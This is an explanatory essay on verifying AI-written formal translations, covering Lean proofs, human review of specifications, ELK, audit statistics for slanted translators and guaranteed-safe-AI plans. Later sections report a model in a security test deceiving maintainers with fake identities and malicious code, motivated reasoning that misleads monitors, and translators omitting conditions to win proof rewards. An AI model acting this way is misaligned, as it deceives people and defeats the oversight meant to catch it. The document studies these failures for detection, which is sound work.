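Each additional translator makes it less likely that all of them have missed the same thing by chance, but this doesn't help if they share the same bias. Suppose three companies reward their translators for successful proofs, and all three translators learn to leave out conditions that are hard to prove. They can then agree on every rule, which makes the bad translation look well supported. If a faithful translator joined them, a majority vote would overrule it. ARc's default rule requires unanimity, so that translator's disagreement would block the approval.

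Gorbett and colleagues show how to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They ask two models about a pair of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If both models accept both claims, they share an error. The two-direction test by Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut relies on the same idea. But these checks can miss consistent errors, such as when a model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, or when a translator always drops the same condition.

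Using diverse checkers helps most when they would fail for different reasons. Adding a model from another company is the easiest way to get diversity, but perhaps the weakest, because that model may have been trained with similar data and rewards. Withholding information from a checker can help even when the models are related, as claimcheck's blind informalizer showed. FOL-Proof's grammar was never rewarded for successful proofs, so that incentive can't have biased it. DafnyCert's evidence is a program that anyone can run to see it produce the wrong number, so it doesn't depend on a model's judgment of the specification.

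Even a diverse set of checks can't determine which of the eight loan translations is correct, because the bank never decided which one it wanted. ARc's policy model comes closest to solving this problem, if people can understand the rules they approve.

The next table applies these points to the three kinds of unfaithful translation. Only the column on honest errors is based on measurements. The other two columns are inferred from what each method compares, because none of these studies tested a translator with a known slant or a goal of its own.

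| Method | Honest error | Bias learned from rewards | Deliberate distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round trip | Catches some errors, with many false alarms | Misses a condition dropped in the first translation | Misses a distortion written as a clear formula |
| claimcheck | Catches most errors in short statements | Should catch omissions unless its own models share the bias | Vulnerable to misleading names and comments |
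| ARc | Catches errors that differ between translators, but leaves most correct answers unapproved | Misses a bias that all its translators share or that is in the policy model | Blocks one dishonest translator if another is honest, but not an unnoticed distortion in the policy model |
| FOL-Proof | Catches nearly all errors in simple sentences | Should catch it in simple sentences | Lets the translator choose among the readings the grammar permits |
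| DafnyCert | Catches loose specifications, not precise but wrong ones | Should catch specifications loosened to make proofs easier | Misses a precise specification of the wrong behaviour |
| IronSpec | Flags loose specifications for a person to judge | Flags specifications that require less than the program does | Can miss a specification and program distorted to match |

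## How far can people check the formal statement themselves?

People can check a formal statement well when it is short and uses definitions that experts have already examined. They often approve incorrect specifications that are unfamiliar, even ones only a few lines long.

### One short definition and 17 million lines

The best case so far is the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge released on November 20, 2026. The Lean and Mathlib communities declared full confidence in it the next day, although nobody could have read its 17 million lines of Lean overnight. They applied four criteria that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posed as questions on the Xena blog earlier that month.

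| Criterion | How the communities checked it |
|---|---|
| The formal statement is the right one | Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted it as part of Mathlib |
| The code compiles | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
| The code proves that statement | Two independent programs matched the proved theorem to Mathlib's statement |
| The proof is valid | Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it |

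Only the first criterion requires someone to judge meaning. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reproduces the statement from Mathlib. Put into words, it is:

```
for every complex number s:
  if   zeta(s) = 0
  and  s is not one of -2, -4, -6, …
  and  s is not 1
  then the real part of s is 1/2
```

The hypothesis doesn't concern the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians have long understood. The condition about 1 is a technicality that arises because Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, while in ordinary mathematics the zeta function has no value at 1.

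The statement is this short only because Mathlib already defines the zeta function. When Sutherland exported the statements of the hypothesis and four related theorems, the file contained 51,692 declarations (definitions, theorems and the like). The full proof had 1,468,418. Someone who wanted to cheat could leave the short statement alone and change the meaning of "zeta" in the declarations that the statement depends on.

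The comparison programs guard against this. The community wrote a separate "challenge" file that states the theorem, leaves a placeholder for the proof, and imports only Mathlib. A program called comparator then checked that Alpöge's library proves exactly that theorem. A second program, con-leche, which has its own implementation of the comparison, gave the same result. Sutherland also confirmed that the 8,322 Mathlib files behind the proof were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones.

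Sutherland had an AI coding agent, Claude Code, run these checks. The web page reporting them includes the files and commands needed to repeat them, so readers don't have to trust the page. The fastest check needs about 50 gigabytes of memory and took under four minutes on a large machine. It uses con-leche, a proof checker Breitner wrote after AI models had become good at finding bugs in such programs. Con-leche comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem.

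The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends using comparator for any proof that might be malicious, including all unreviewed AI-generated proofs.

### A one-line goal for Fermat

Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. In August 2026, a team of Claude agents formalized a proof in eleven days. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the formalization contains 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines. People occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line goal.

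The agents wrote all the statements in between. Other agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone worked on it, and they caught several false ones. No person has to repeat those checks to trust the final theorem. Suppose an agent had misstated Mazur's theorem, one of the deep results the argument needs. Lean would accept no proof of the misstatement if it were false, and if it were true and still led to the goal, Fermat's Last Theorem would still follow. The proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the agents could not have added an assumption of their own.

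A translated leave policy doesn't have this protection. Its rules are axioms, so a person has to read each one as carefully as the query.

Even for the Fermat proof, an outsider couldn't easily repeat the other checks. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the code, but his computer ran out of memory while compiling it. He declined to vouch for the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

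### When the code proves something else

A statement can be wrong even when it looks familiar. Xena gives this version of Fermat's Last Theorem, here in words:

```
for all natural numbers a, b, c and n:
  if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ
```

In Lean, the natural numbers include 0. If a, b and c are all 0 and n is 3, the two sides are equal, so the statement is false. Lean still compiles it because it is a meaningful statement, but no proof of it will ever compile.

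That makes this mistake fairly safe. A statement that is too easy is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a proof of it. If someone excluded 0 but also restricted n to multiples of 4, the theorem would be true, and its proof would need little more than Fermat's seventeenth-century argument. A mathematician would notice the restriction at once, but someone who saw only the theorem's name and that Lean had accepted the proof would miss it.

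Buzzard counts 290 results with Lean code among the mathematics papers that OpenAI released together in autumn 2026. In about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper.

OpenAI never claimed otherwise. Buzzard has the impression that it published before some of the formalizations were complete. Still, a reader who saw "comes with Lean code" could easily have assumed that Lean had checked the main result. The problem may extend beyond those 38. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the formal versions differ from the written ones "in subtle or significant ways".

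### Statements too long to read

Some theorems need definitions that Mathlib doesn't have yet. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib. Anyone who wants to check that it states the conjecture correctly has to understand those lines first.

The classification of finite simple groups is a harder case, because a proof already exists. The theorem lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, including 26 exceptional "sporadic" groups. The company Axiom announced a formal proof based on Tau Ceti, a library of AI-generated Lean code. The file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines of that library, about 5,600 of which contain the definitions the statement depends on. Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully. He thinks the best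 evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

A successful proof is evidence only against definitions that make the list too narrow. If a faulty definition left a real group off the list, the theorem would be false and the proof would fail. But a definition that made the list too broad would make the theorem weaker and easier to prove. A successful proof is therefore good evidence against random slips, since many of them would have made the theorem false. It is poor evidence against a translator that chooses errors to help the proof succeed, because those errors would broaden the list.

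Experts can find unfaithful statements in finished proofs if they take the time. For *Paper2Lean* (2026), four experts compared 20 papers on mathematical optimization with their Lean versions. Two experts read each paper, and together the four found 21 discrepancies, all in code that Lean had accepted with no proofs missing.

This kind of reading is slow. In *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026), four experts took about eight person-months to annotate a benchmark of paired statements and the definitions behind them. Some pairs are impossible to judge without those definitions, because they are faithful under one interpretation and unfaithful under another.

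Experts don't always agree either. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, had three reviewers judge Lean versions of university-level statements without seeing one another's verdicts. Each pair of reviewers agreed on between 76% and 91% of cases. One dispute concerned a map that sends x to the pair (x, 1). In Lean, the translator stated only that different inputs give different outputs. Mathlib's version of the map preserves the algebraic structure by construction, so the translator didn't state that property separately. One reviewer accepted the translation and two rejected it.

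Newer models also make checking harder because their translations seldom contain errors. When Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on 227 statements each, their automatic criterion rejected 54 translations that compiled. A closer review, also by AI models, classified only four of those as translation errors. A person reading the same translations would have to stay alert through hundreds of good ones.

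### Can people tell what a specification allows?

Researchers often describe formal specifications as easy for people to interpret. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) looked at 25 papers that made such claims about temporal logic, which expresses what must happen and when. None had tested the claim on people outside the research team.

Siu and colleagues then ran a test with 62 adults, some from the general public and some from research groups that work with formal logic. The participants saw a starting position in a simple game of capture the flag and a specification in signal temporal logic that limited how the blue team could move. They had to decide whether blue would win however it moved within those limits. Here is an invented specification of the same general kind:

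```
within 20 steps:  blue reaches the flag
within 40 steps:  blue is back in its home area
```

The right answer is that the specification is invalid, because blue must avoid the red players and these two lines allow a route that runs into one. They also allow winning routes, which are easy to picture.

On average, participants got 45% of their 30 answers right. They chose from three options: valid, invalid because no route fits, and invalid because blue could lose. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%.

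People were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those under which blue could lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants looked for one winning route and stopped when they found it. Checking a leave policy only against the case of a single long-serving employee has the same flaw.

The questions presented the specification as a formula, in English or as a decision tree. People preferred the English but didn't do significantly better with it, so unfamiliar symbols weren't the main obstacle. Those who knew formal logic scored somewhat higher, but they were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

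The experiment doesn't show how well a trained engineer would check a familiar system. The game was new to everyone, and working out every route a set of rules allows is harder than understanding the rules. But anyone who approves a specification has to do the harder task, because the solver will accept whatever the rules permit.

Training doesn't remove the difficulty. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) reports that researchers in formal methods and robotics made mistakes similar to students' when working with a related logic.

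*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) offers more encouraging evidence. People with no training in logic used a guided interface to build formal queries about how an AI agent moved among other cars. They mostly understood the results and improved with practice. But a common mistake was to check the start and end of a scene and overlook a condition on what happened in between.

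### Programmers approve wrong assertions

Even programmers often miss mistakes in short pieces of code. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed 86 programmers Python functions, each with a description and an AI-generated assertion about the function's output. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a condition is false, so it acts as a small specification. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases.

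The gap was widest for a function that returns the items two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. For the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, the right result is a single 1, but the incorrect assertion required 1, 1 because it kept repeats from the first list. Among programmers who saw a correct assertion for this function, 92% judged it correctly, compared with 10% of those who saw the incorrect one.

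Programmers were also quicker to accept an incorrect assertion than to reject one, taking an average of 97 seconds compared with 123. More experienced programmers were no more accurate.

These errors are less worrying for a translation pipeline than the opposite kind, where an assertion accepts wrong outputs. Kaufman and colleagues counted an assertion as incorrect if it rejected some right output, which anyone could discover by running enough examples through a working program. An assertion that accepted wrong outputs could still count as correct, so the programmers also rated how completely each assertion described the function. Their ratings of the correct assertions rose with the number of bugs those assertions could catch, but the correlation was only 0.18 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), so the programmers had only a slight ability to tell how much an assertion left out.

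Explanations in English didn't help on average, even when they were accurate. Some omitted a condition in the assertion, and programmers who read these were less accurate than those who read exact explanations, and more confident than those who had no explanation. A translator that explains its formulas to users could therefore make them more confident without making them better at spotting faults. The back-translations from the previous section carry some of the same risk when a person reads them instead of the formula.

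### What a contract lacks

Conditions for checking the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis were almost ideal. Mathematicians had agreed on what the hypothesis means long before any AI tried to prove it. The formal version was already public, in a library whose users had reasons to correct it because they relied on it for their own work. When the proof appeared, dozens of people wanted to know whether it was right, and some had powerful computers available. Fermat's Last Theorem was similarly prominent. According to Xena Project's *FLT* (2026), it was the last unformalized theorem on a list of 100 formalization challenges that mathematicians had used as a benchmark for 20 years.

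The parties to a supply contract may disagree about what "reasonable notice" means, and may have chosen those words because they disagreed. No public library defines the contract's terms. Perhaps only three people will ever read the formal version, and at least one of them may read it in a hurry.

More people understand a hospital's rule about when to give a drug, but they are doctors, and few doctors can read formal logic. A formal model of the physical world, such as one that predicts whether a robot's movement could injure somebody, is even harder to check. Its axioms describe people and objects, so somebody has to compare them with the world as well as with a text.

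Advanced mathematics can lose the same advantages. The classification of finite simple groups is a famous theorem, but no one is known to have read the definitions behind it carefully. The Riemann proof kept these advantages because of earlier work on Mathlib, not simply because it was mathematics.

### What other fields could copy

The comparison program is the easiest part to copy. A bank could approve a file of lending rules once, and a short program, with no AI model involved, could check that every later formal statement contains exactly those rules and differs only in the facts about the applicant. The same check would have caught all the axioms that GPT-5 added to its locked formal statements. It wouldn't catch mistakes in the approved rules or facts that the translator recorded incorrectly.

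Shared definitions would take longer. If a hundred banks used one public definition of "default", a mistake in it would affect them all, but a hundred sets of lawyers would also have a reason to look for it. Each bank's own rules could then be short, like the statement of the Riemann hypothesis, because they would rely on difficult definitions that many people had already read. This suits common terms such as income, age or months of service, but does little for a new clause that two companies have invented.

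People could also judge example behaviours instead of formulas. Siu and colleagues suggest showing users examples of what a specification allows, or asking them to choose between several specifications, which might counter the tendency to approve whatever they see. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a similar system, which starts with a large set of candidate formulas. A user who can't read the formulas labels example behaviours as right or wrong, and each label eliminates every formula inconsistent with it. At best, each label halves the set, so 20 labels could be enough to pick one formula out of a million.

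The lending rule from earlier had eight possible translations, and three invented applicants would settle which one the bank wants:

| Applicant, with no guarantor | If the bank would approve | If the bank would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Salary of 28,000, freelance income of 4,000, clean record | Freelance income counts | It doesn't count |
| Salary of 35,000, failed to repay a loan 30 months ago | "Recent" means 24 months | "Recent" means 36 months |
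| Salary of 35,000, missed one payment last month | A missed payment isn't a default | It is a default |

A bank manager can answer these without knowing any logic. The questions also make the bank decide things that it had never decided.

The method depends on who draws up the candidates. If all eight translations omitted the rule about guarantors, these three applicants would not reveal the omission, because none of them has a guarantor. A translator could therefore hide a condition by leaving it out of every candidate and letting the manager choose freely among them. The candidates and test cases should come from a source other than the translator, such as a program that generates them systematically, or people whose job is to look for loopholes. Siu and colleagues suggest that training for auditors, quality inspectors and lawyers may offer lessons, since those professions already practise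 finding cases that break the rules.

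## How could deliberate distortion be told apart from error?

A reviewer who finds a condition missing from a formula can rarely tell whether the translator overlooked it or left it out on purpose. Researchers can learn more by changing something that shouldn't matter to an honest translator, such as who gains from the verdict, and seeing whether the formula changes too. Such tests can show that a slant isn't random, but it is much harder to show that the model intended it.

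### Why a model might write what reviewers accept

A capable translator may understand a text better than the people who check its work. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why training may not lead such a model to share what it knows.

Their example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the camera will show after any series of actions. If it predicts a picture of a diamond because a thief will have left a convincing fake, it must contain information about the fake. To extract that information, the developers train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on easy cases, where people are sure of the answer.

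Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. The "direct translator" translates what the predictor has worked out about the diamond into human terms. The "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the video would believe and reports that. In easy cases the person is right, so both reporters give the same answer and the training data can't distinguish them. They disagree when a fake fools the person, but the developers have no reliable labels for those cases. Labelling mistakes favour the human simulator, because it copies them while the direct translator is penalised for being right.

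The same thing could happen with formulas. A developer might train a translator on contracts and reward it when a reviewer approves the result. One contract lets either party cancel with 30 days' notice, but a schedule sixty pages later denies the supplier that right in the first year. A faithful formula includes the exception, but a reviewer who has forgotten the schedule sees no basis for it and rejects the formula. The translator gets more reward for leaving the exception out, even though it has read the schedule.

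This falls between a learned bias and a deliberate distortion. Christiano and colleagues count a case as a failure only if the model understands the question, gives a clearly wrong answer, and knows it is wrong. The contract translator could meet all three conditions without having a goal of its own.

### Would better training data help?

Christiano and colleagues consider several remedies and look for a situation in which each would fail. In one, a person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels the video. The operator knows which trick was used, so the labels are correct even when the watchers are fooled. This defeats a reporter that copies an ordinary watcher, but not one that simulates an extremely thorough person who checks for every trick a human could think of. That reporter would still miss a trick based on physics that no human understands.

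AI assistants could teach people the missing physics. But training may discover useful patterns with far less computation than any process that people can follow, so the assistants might need much more computing power than the vault system. A more speculative remedy is to search for the way of understanding the world that lets people predict the video best, and have them adopt it. That understanding might not include the concept of a diamond, in which case people couldn't use it to tell whether the diamond is there.

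Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to change the reward instead of the data. A human simulator's answers depend only on what the camera shows, so a developer could reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. But a reporter could use that state as a source of randomness to choose among explanations that fit the video, which would make its answers vary more without making them more honest.

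These counterexamples show only that training could produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues deliberately look for the worst case. They also find it plausible that training would produce an honest reporter, because the predictor has already inferred what is happening and reporting it directly may be the most natural way to answer.

### What changes when the answer is a formula

A solver can turn a hard question for the reviewer into an easy one. Given versions of the contract formula with and without the exception, it can find a case where they disagree, such as a supplier who gives notice in the third month, and the client can then say how that case should be decided. For software, a developer can test whether a specification rejects programs known to be wrong, which gives a label that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. The reward can then depend on something other than a reviewer's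 approval.

However, if the translator writes only the version without the exception, the solver has nothing to compare it with, and the translation does not show what the model understood from the schedule.

The argument also fits some texts better than others. Christiano and colleagues limit themselves to questions of plain fact, such as whether a diamond is in a vault. The contract example is close to this, because the exception is written in the text. In the loan example, the bank never decided what "recent" means, so there is no right answer for the translator to report. The closest match to the vault is a formal model of the physical world, such as one that predicts whether a robot will hit somebody, because a capable translator could know facts about the robot that reviewers don't.

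### Swapping who benefits

A paired-input test keeps the facts the same and changes only who gains. For example, an AI agent might translate requests for access to customer records into formal statements, so that a solver can apply the company's security rules. The tester writes two versions of one request, one from the translating agent and one from a different agent. Both cite the same repair job and the same manager's approval. Once a program has replaced both agents' names with the same label, the two formal statements should be equivalent. The solver can check this, so the tester doesn't need to know the correct translation.

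One mismatched pair means little, since translations vary between runs anyway. Over many mismatched pairs, random error should favour the translator's own request about half the time. If the share is clearly higher, the translator's choices depend on who benefits, which random error can't explain.

The translator might be lenient because training taught the model to trust requests labelled as its own, not because leniency gives it an advantage. To check this, the tester could add a version in which approving the agent's request would lead the company to replace the model. A translator acting from habit would be as lenient as before, while one protecting its position would become stricter. This test works only if the tester has correctly guessed the model's goal.

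No one seems to have published a test of translators that swaps who benefits. The nearest is the experiment by Gui and colleagues on altered proofs, where models often restored the original number. Paired translations can therefore be wrong for reasons unrelated to anyone's interests. Checking the change also took some care. For example, the judge model was told that 6.5 may appear in Lean as 13/2, whereas a solver would treat the two as equal without being told.

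### How many cases an audit needs

An auditor can look for the same kind of slant in a translator's real work. Assume that 10% of translations are wrong and that honest errors favour each side equally often. The auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting a shift to 60/40, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no slant. If p is the share of errors that favour one side, the number of errors needed is:

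n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

The constants 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. With p = 0.6, the top of the fraction is 0.98 + 0.41 = 1.39 and the bottom is 0.1, and squaring the result gives about 194 errors. Since one translation in ten is wrong, the auditor has to check about 1,940 translations to find that many.

The next table repeats this for other slants. Its second column assumes that the honest errors split evenly and that the whole excess is deliberate.

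| Split of errors | Deliberate distortions per 1,000 translations | Errors needed | Translations to audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70/30 | 40 | 47 | 470 |
| 60/40 | 20 | 194 | 1,940 |
| 55/45 | 10 | about 780 | about 7,800 |
| 52/48 | 4 | about 4,900 | about 49,000 |
| 51/49 | 2 | about 19,600 | about 196,000 |

Halving the slant in the errors roughly quadruples the number of translations the auditor must check. A more accurate translator again reduces that number. If only 2% of translations are wrong, four distortions per 1,000 are enough to produce a 60/40 split, and the auditor needs about 9,700 translations instead of 49,000.

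A slant limited to rare cases is much harder to find by random sampling. Suppose errors split 60/40 in the 1% of translations that concern the agent's own access, and evenly everywhere else. The overall split would be 50.1/49.9, and a random audit would need almost 20 million translations to detect it. An auditor who suspected those cases would have the same chance of detecting the slant after checking 1,940 of them, but the agent would have to produce about 194,000 translations to yield that many.

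These figures assume that the auditor recognises every error and can say whom it favours. They also assume that honest errors split evenly, which often isn't true. LINC's errors, for instance, leaned towards Uncertain. Paired inputs avoid both problems, because each request has its own comparison and the auditor counts only mismatched pairs. The formula is the same, so 194 mismatched pairs would reveal a 60/40 slant. A company can easily generate thousands of pairs, but the result is useful only if the translator handles them the same way as real requests.

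### Deliberate deception in a security test

The best-documented recent case of a model deceiving people comes from July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested models' hacking skills by asking them to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that its model Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards.

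In the worst run, a mistake in the instructions ruled out the intended route into the network. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and emailed the maintainers while posing as a human. When an outside developer warned the maintainers about the code, the model created another fake account to vouch for it. The maintainers did not accept the code, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that the incident caused no real-world harm. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

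Semafor also reports that the model told people its malicious code was an innocent mistake. A translator caught leaving out a condition could give the same excuse, and it would be more believable because honest translators often leave conditions out.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, and the other four in 1% or less. Before release, Anthropic had rated Mythos 5's behaviour as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8, so how a model behaves in one set of tests can poorly predict how it behaves in another. For the same reason, behaviour in hacking tests is weak evidence of how a model would behave when translating, and Järviniemi and colleagues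 don't claim their findings apply beyond cybersecurity.

No study seems to have found deliberate distortion in a translation step. Kim and colleagues report "no systematic exploitation" when models translated and proved in a single pass, and the axioms that GPT-5 added in their two-stage test don't establish intent.

### Changing the stakes or the chance of a check

Another test gives a translator the same rule with different notes attached. In one version the translator might be told that a lawyer will read every formula, and in another that nobody will. If omissions that favour the translator disappear only when it expects a lawyer, it was able to translate faithfully in the other cases and didn't. It might also take more care when someone is checking, but that should reduce errors whether or not they favour the translator, so the tester needs to check whether the favourable ones fall by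 more than the rest.

Järviniemi and colleagues did something similar with the hacking incident. They took the summary that Mythos 5 used to keep track of its work, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and let the model continue in a simulation. Even with 16 additions, it kept attacking in every sample. When they also added a section with an instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

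Timing seems to matter a good deal. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic replayed the original run from various points without real internet access. From early points, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, but in only 13% when Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention possible harm to real people. Once the attack had begun, the model stopped on its own in 2% of replays, and in 5% when the edited transcript showed that the developers were real. Anthropic suggests that "momentum" had built up. If translators behave similarly, a tester should attach the note before the work begins, because a model halfway through a contract might ignore it.

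Good behaviour in such a test is hard to interpret. Newer Anthropic models attacked far less often than Mythos 5, but they also showed much more awareness that they might be in an alignment test, and Järviniemi and colleagues can't say whether that awareness explains the improvement. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes the same difficulty with an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

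A model may also disbelieve what the tester tells it. In 89% of the simulated runs, GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. A model that doesn't mention any suspicions may still have them. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in its reasoning in only 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the task was for, 45% of its answers identified an alignment test.

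### What models say about their own work

A tester can also ask the model, in a separate conversation, whether a formula is faithful. If the model points out a condition that it left out while working, it didn't leave it out through ignorance. In the replays by Järviniemi and colleagues, six of seven models often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The result depended partly on how the question was worded. When the models were asked simply whether the maintainer was real, only three showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

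If a model rejects a faulty specification that it wrote earlier, that doesn't show the fault was deliberate, because honest models also notice mistakes in review that they missed while writing. GPT-5.3 Codex, for example, rejected most of its own faulty specifications when it judged them later.

Written reasoning can provide stronger evidence, because a model sometimes writes down its plan. In Case 177, DeepSeek-R1 wrote in its trace that its reading would make the theorem trivial. But a trace with no such remark shows little. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm. A monitor that searched for such reasoning would therefore have missed at least 43% of each model's attacks.

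The reasons that models do give can be bad. Mythos 5 often argued that the maintainer was an AI character planted by the test's designers. It cited, among other things, a file in the project called CLAUDE.md, but a human developer who uses AI coding tools could easily have one too. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument and counted them in the models' answers. Every one supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 gave more of these arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the task, though they had no information about the model's training that could confirm it.

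Auditors could adapt this count for translators. They would collect the reasons a translator gives for its readings, pick out those that don't support the reading, and check whether they mostly favour one outcome. If the translator is only making errors, its bad reasons should fall on both sides. If the bank's translator gave poor reasons for excluding freelance income but never for including it, that would suggest it chose the verdict before finding reasons for it.

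It is still unclear how often a model's stated reason is the real one. Järviniemi and colleagues could not independently verify the reasoning or the answers, since both came from the model. Their additions to the summary made Mythos 5 say more often that the attack would harm a real person, but it attacked just as often, so the attack probably didn't depend on a belief that the target was simulated. In Anthropic's replays, however, editing the early reasoning changed what the model did next, so the reasoning did influence its actions at that stage.

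Motivated reasoning can also mislead a monitor that reads it. In a separate incident at Anthropic, the company's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified. A translator's plausible note about why a clause needs no formula could mislead a reviewer in the same way.

### Reading a model's internal activity

A probe is a small program trained to predict something from a model's internal activity, such as whether the formula the model is writing is faithful. If a reliable probe predicted that a formula was unfaithful while the translator was still writing it, that would be good evidence that the model had this information, but it wouldn't show why the model wrote it anyway.

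The probe has the same problem as the reporter in the vault. If people label its training examples, it may learn to detect formulas that look unfaithful to people, and miss the ones that people miss. To reduce this risk, a developer can delete a condition from a vetted formula and use a solver to confirm that the meaning has changed, so the label doesn't depend on anyone noticing the deletion. But a deletion that the developer made may not produce the same internal activity in the model as one that the model chose to make.

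There is little evidence on how reliable such readings are, and none of it comes from translation. In the experiment by Gorbett and colleagues, pairs of related models both accepted 9.8% of false claims, so the typical error rate for a single model was at least that high. With an error rate like that, most alarms would be false when distortions are rare. If one formula in 1,000 is a deliberate distortion and a probe wrongly flags 10% of the others, an auditor will get about 100 false alarms for each real case, so one alarm is far too little evidence to accuse a translator. But if the probe also flags the real distortions, an auditor who reads only the flagged formulas would find a distortion in about one of every 100, instead of one in 1,000.

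## What does this mean for safety plans that rest on formal proof?

Some researchers want developers to prove that a powerful AI system is safe before anyone relies on it. A proof checker's result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, so these plans could let an untrusted AI search for proofs. Letting it write the statements to be proved is much riskier. The risk is lowest when people write a specification once and keep it, and highest when a model produces a new translation for every question.

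### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes a family of such plans, each with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier uses the world model to check the system against the specification and issues a certificate. The certificate can be a proof that the system always meets the specification or an upper limit on the probability that it won't.

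Suppose a warehouse robot moves at 2 metres per second and needs one second and one metre to stop. The specification is that the robot must never be moving when it touches a person. In the world model, people walk at 1.5 metres per second or less. A verifier can prove that the robot is safe if it brakes whenever someone comes within 3 metres, because the two cover at most 2.5 metres before it stops. But if someone runs towards it at 4 metres per second, the robot will still be moving when they meet, even though the proof is valid, because the world model is wrong about how fast people move.

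Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to include their own uncertainty, and give a simple formula for its effect. Suppose a system is proved safe for n steps, and the world model is wrong with probability at most ε (epsilon) at each step. Then:

probability that the system is safe in reality ≥ (1 − ε)ⁿ

Over 1,000 steps, an ε of 1 in 10,000 guarantees safety with a probability of about 90%, while an ε of 1 in 1,000 guarantees it with a probability of only 37%. The proof is equally valid in both cases. Someone has to estimate ε by comparing the model with the world, because the formulas alone don't show that the model left out runners.

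### Where translation enters the plan

Engineers can write a world model by hand for an aircraft controller, but probably not for a system that deals with the whole economy. For such cases, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write the world model as a program that includes probabilities. They rank world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety each would provide. A world model written this way could reach level 2 or 3, or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit it. Level 3 requires human experts to audit the whole model.

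"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks specifications on a scale from 0 to 7. At level 3, people write specifications by hand for a few properties that are fairly easy to formalize. At level 5, an AI system assembles a specification from parts that people have audited. At level 4, the specification is a logical formula, but neural networks decide whether some of its terms apply, such as whether something counts as a pedestrian. Translation then continues for as long as the system runs, and the proof does not protect against a network that has learned to report pedestrians as red lights.

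The plan for building a good verifier involves a lot of translation, even though the verifier doesn't translate anything when it checks a proof. Language models would translate the mathematical and computer science literature into formal statements, and a second model would try to prove them. A translation would count as correct if the second model proved the statement and the statement was as useful as the original for proving other results. Correct translations would then become training data for the translator.

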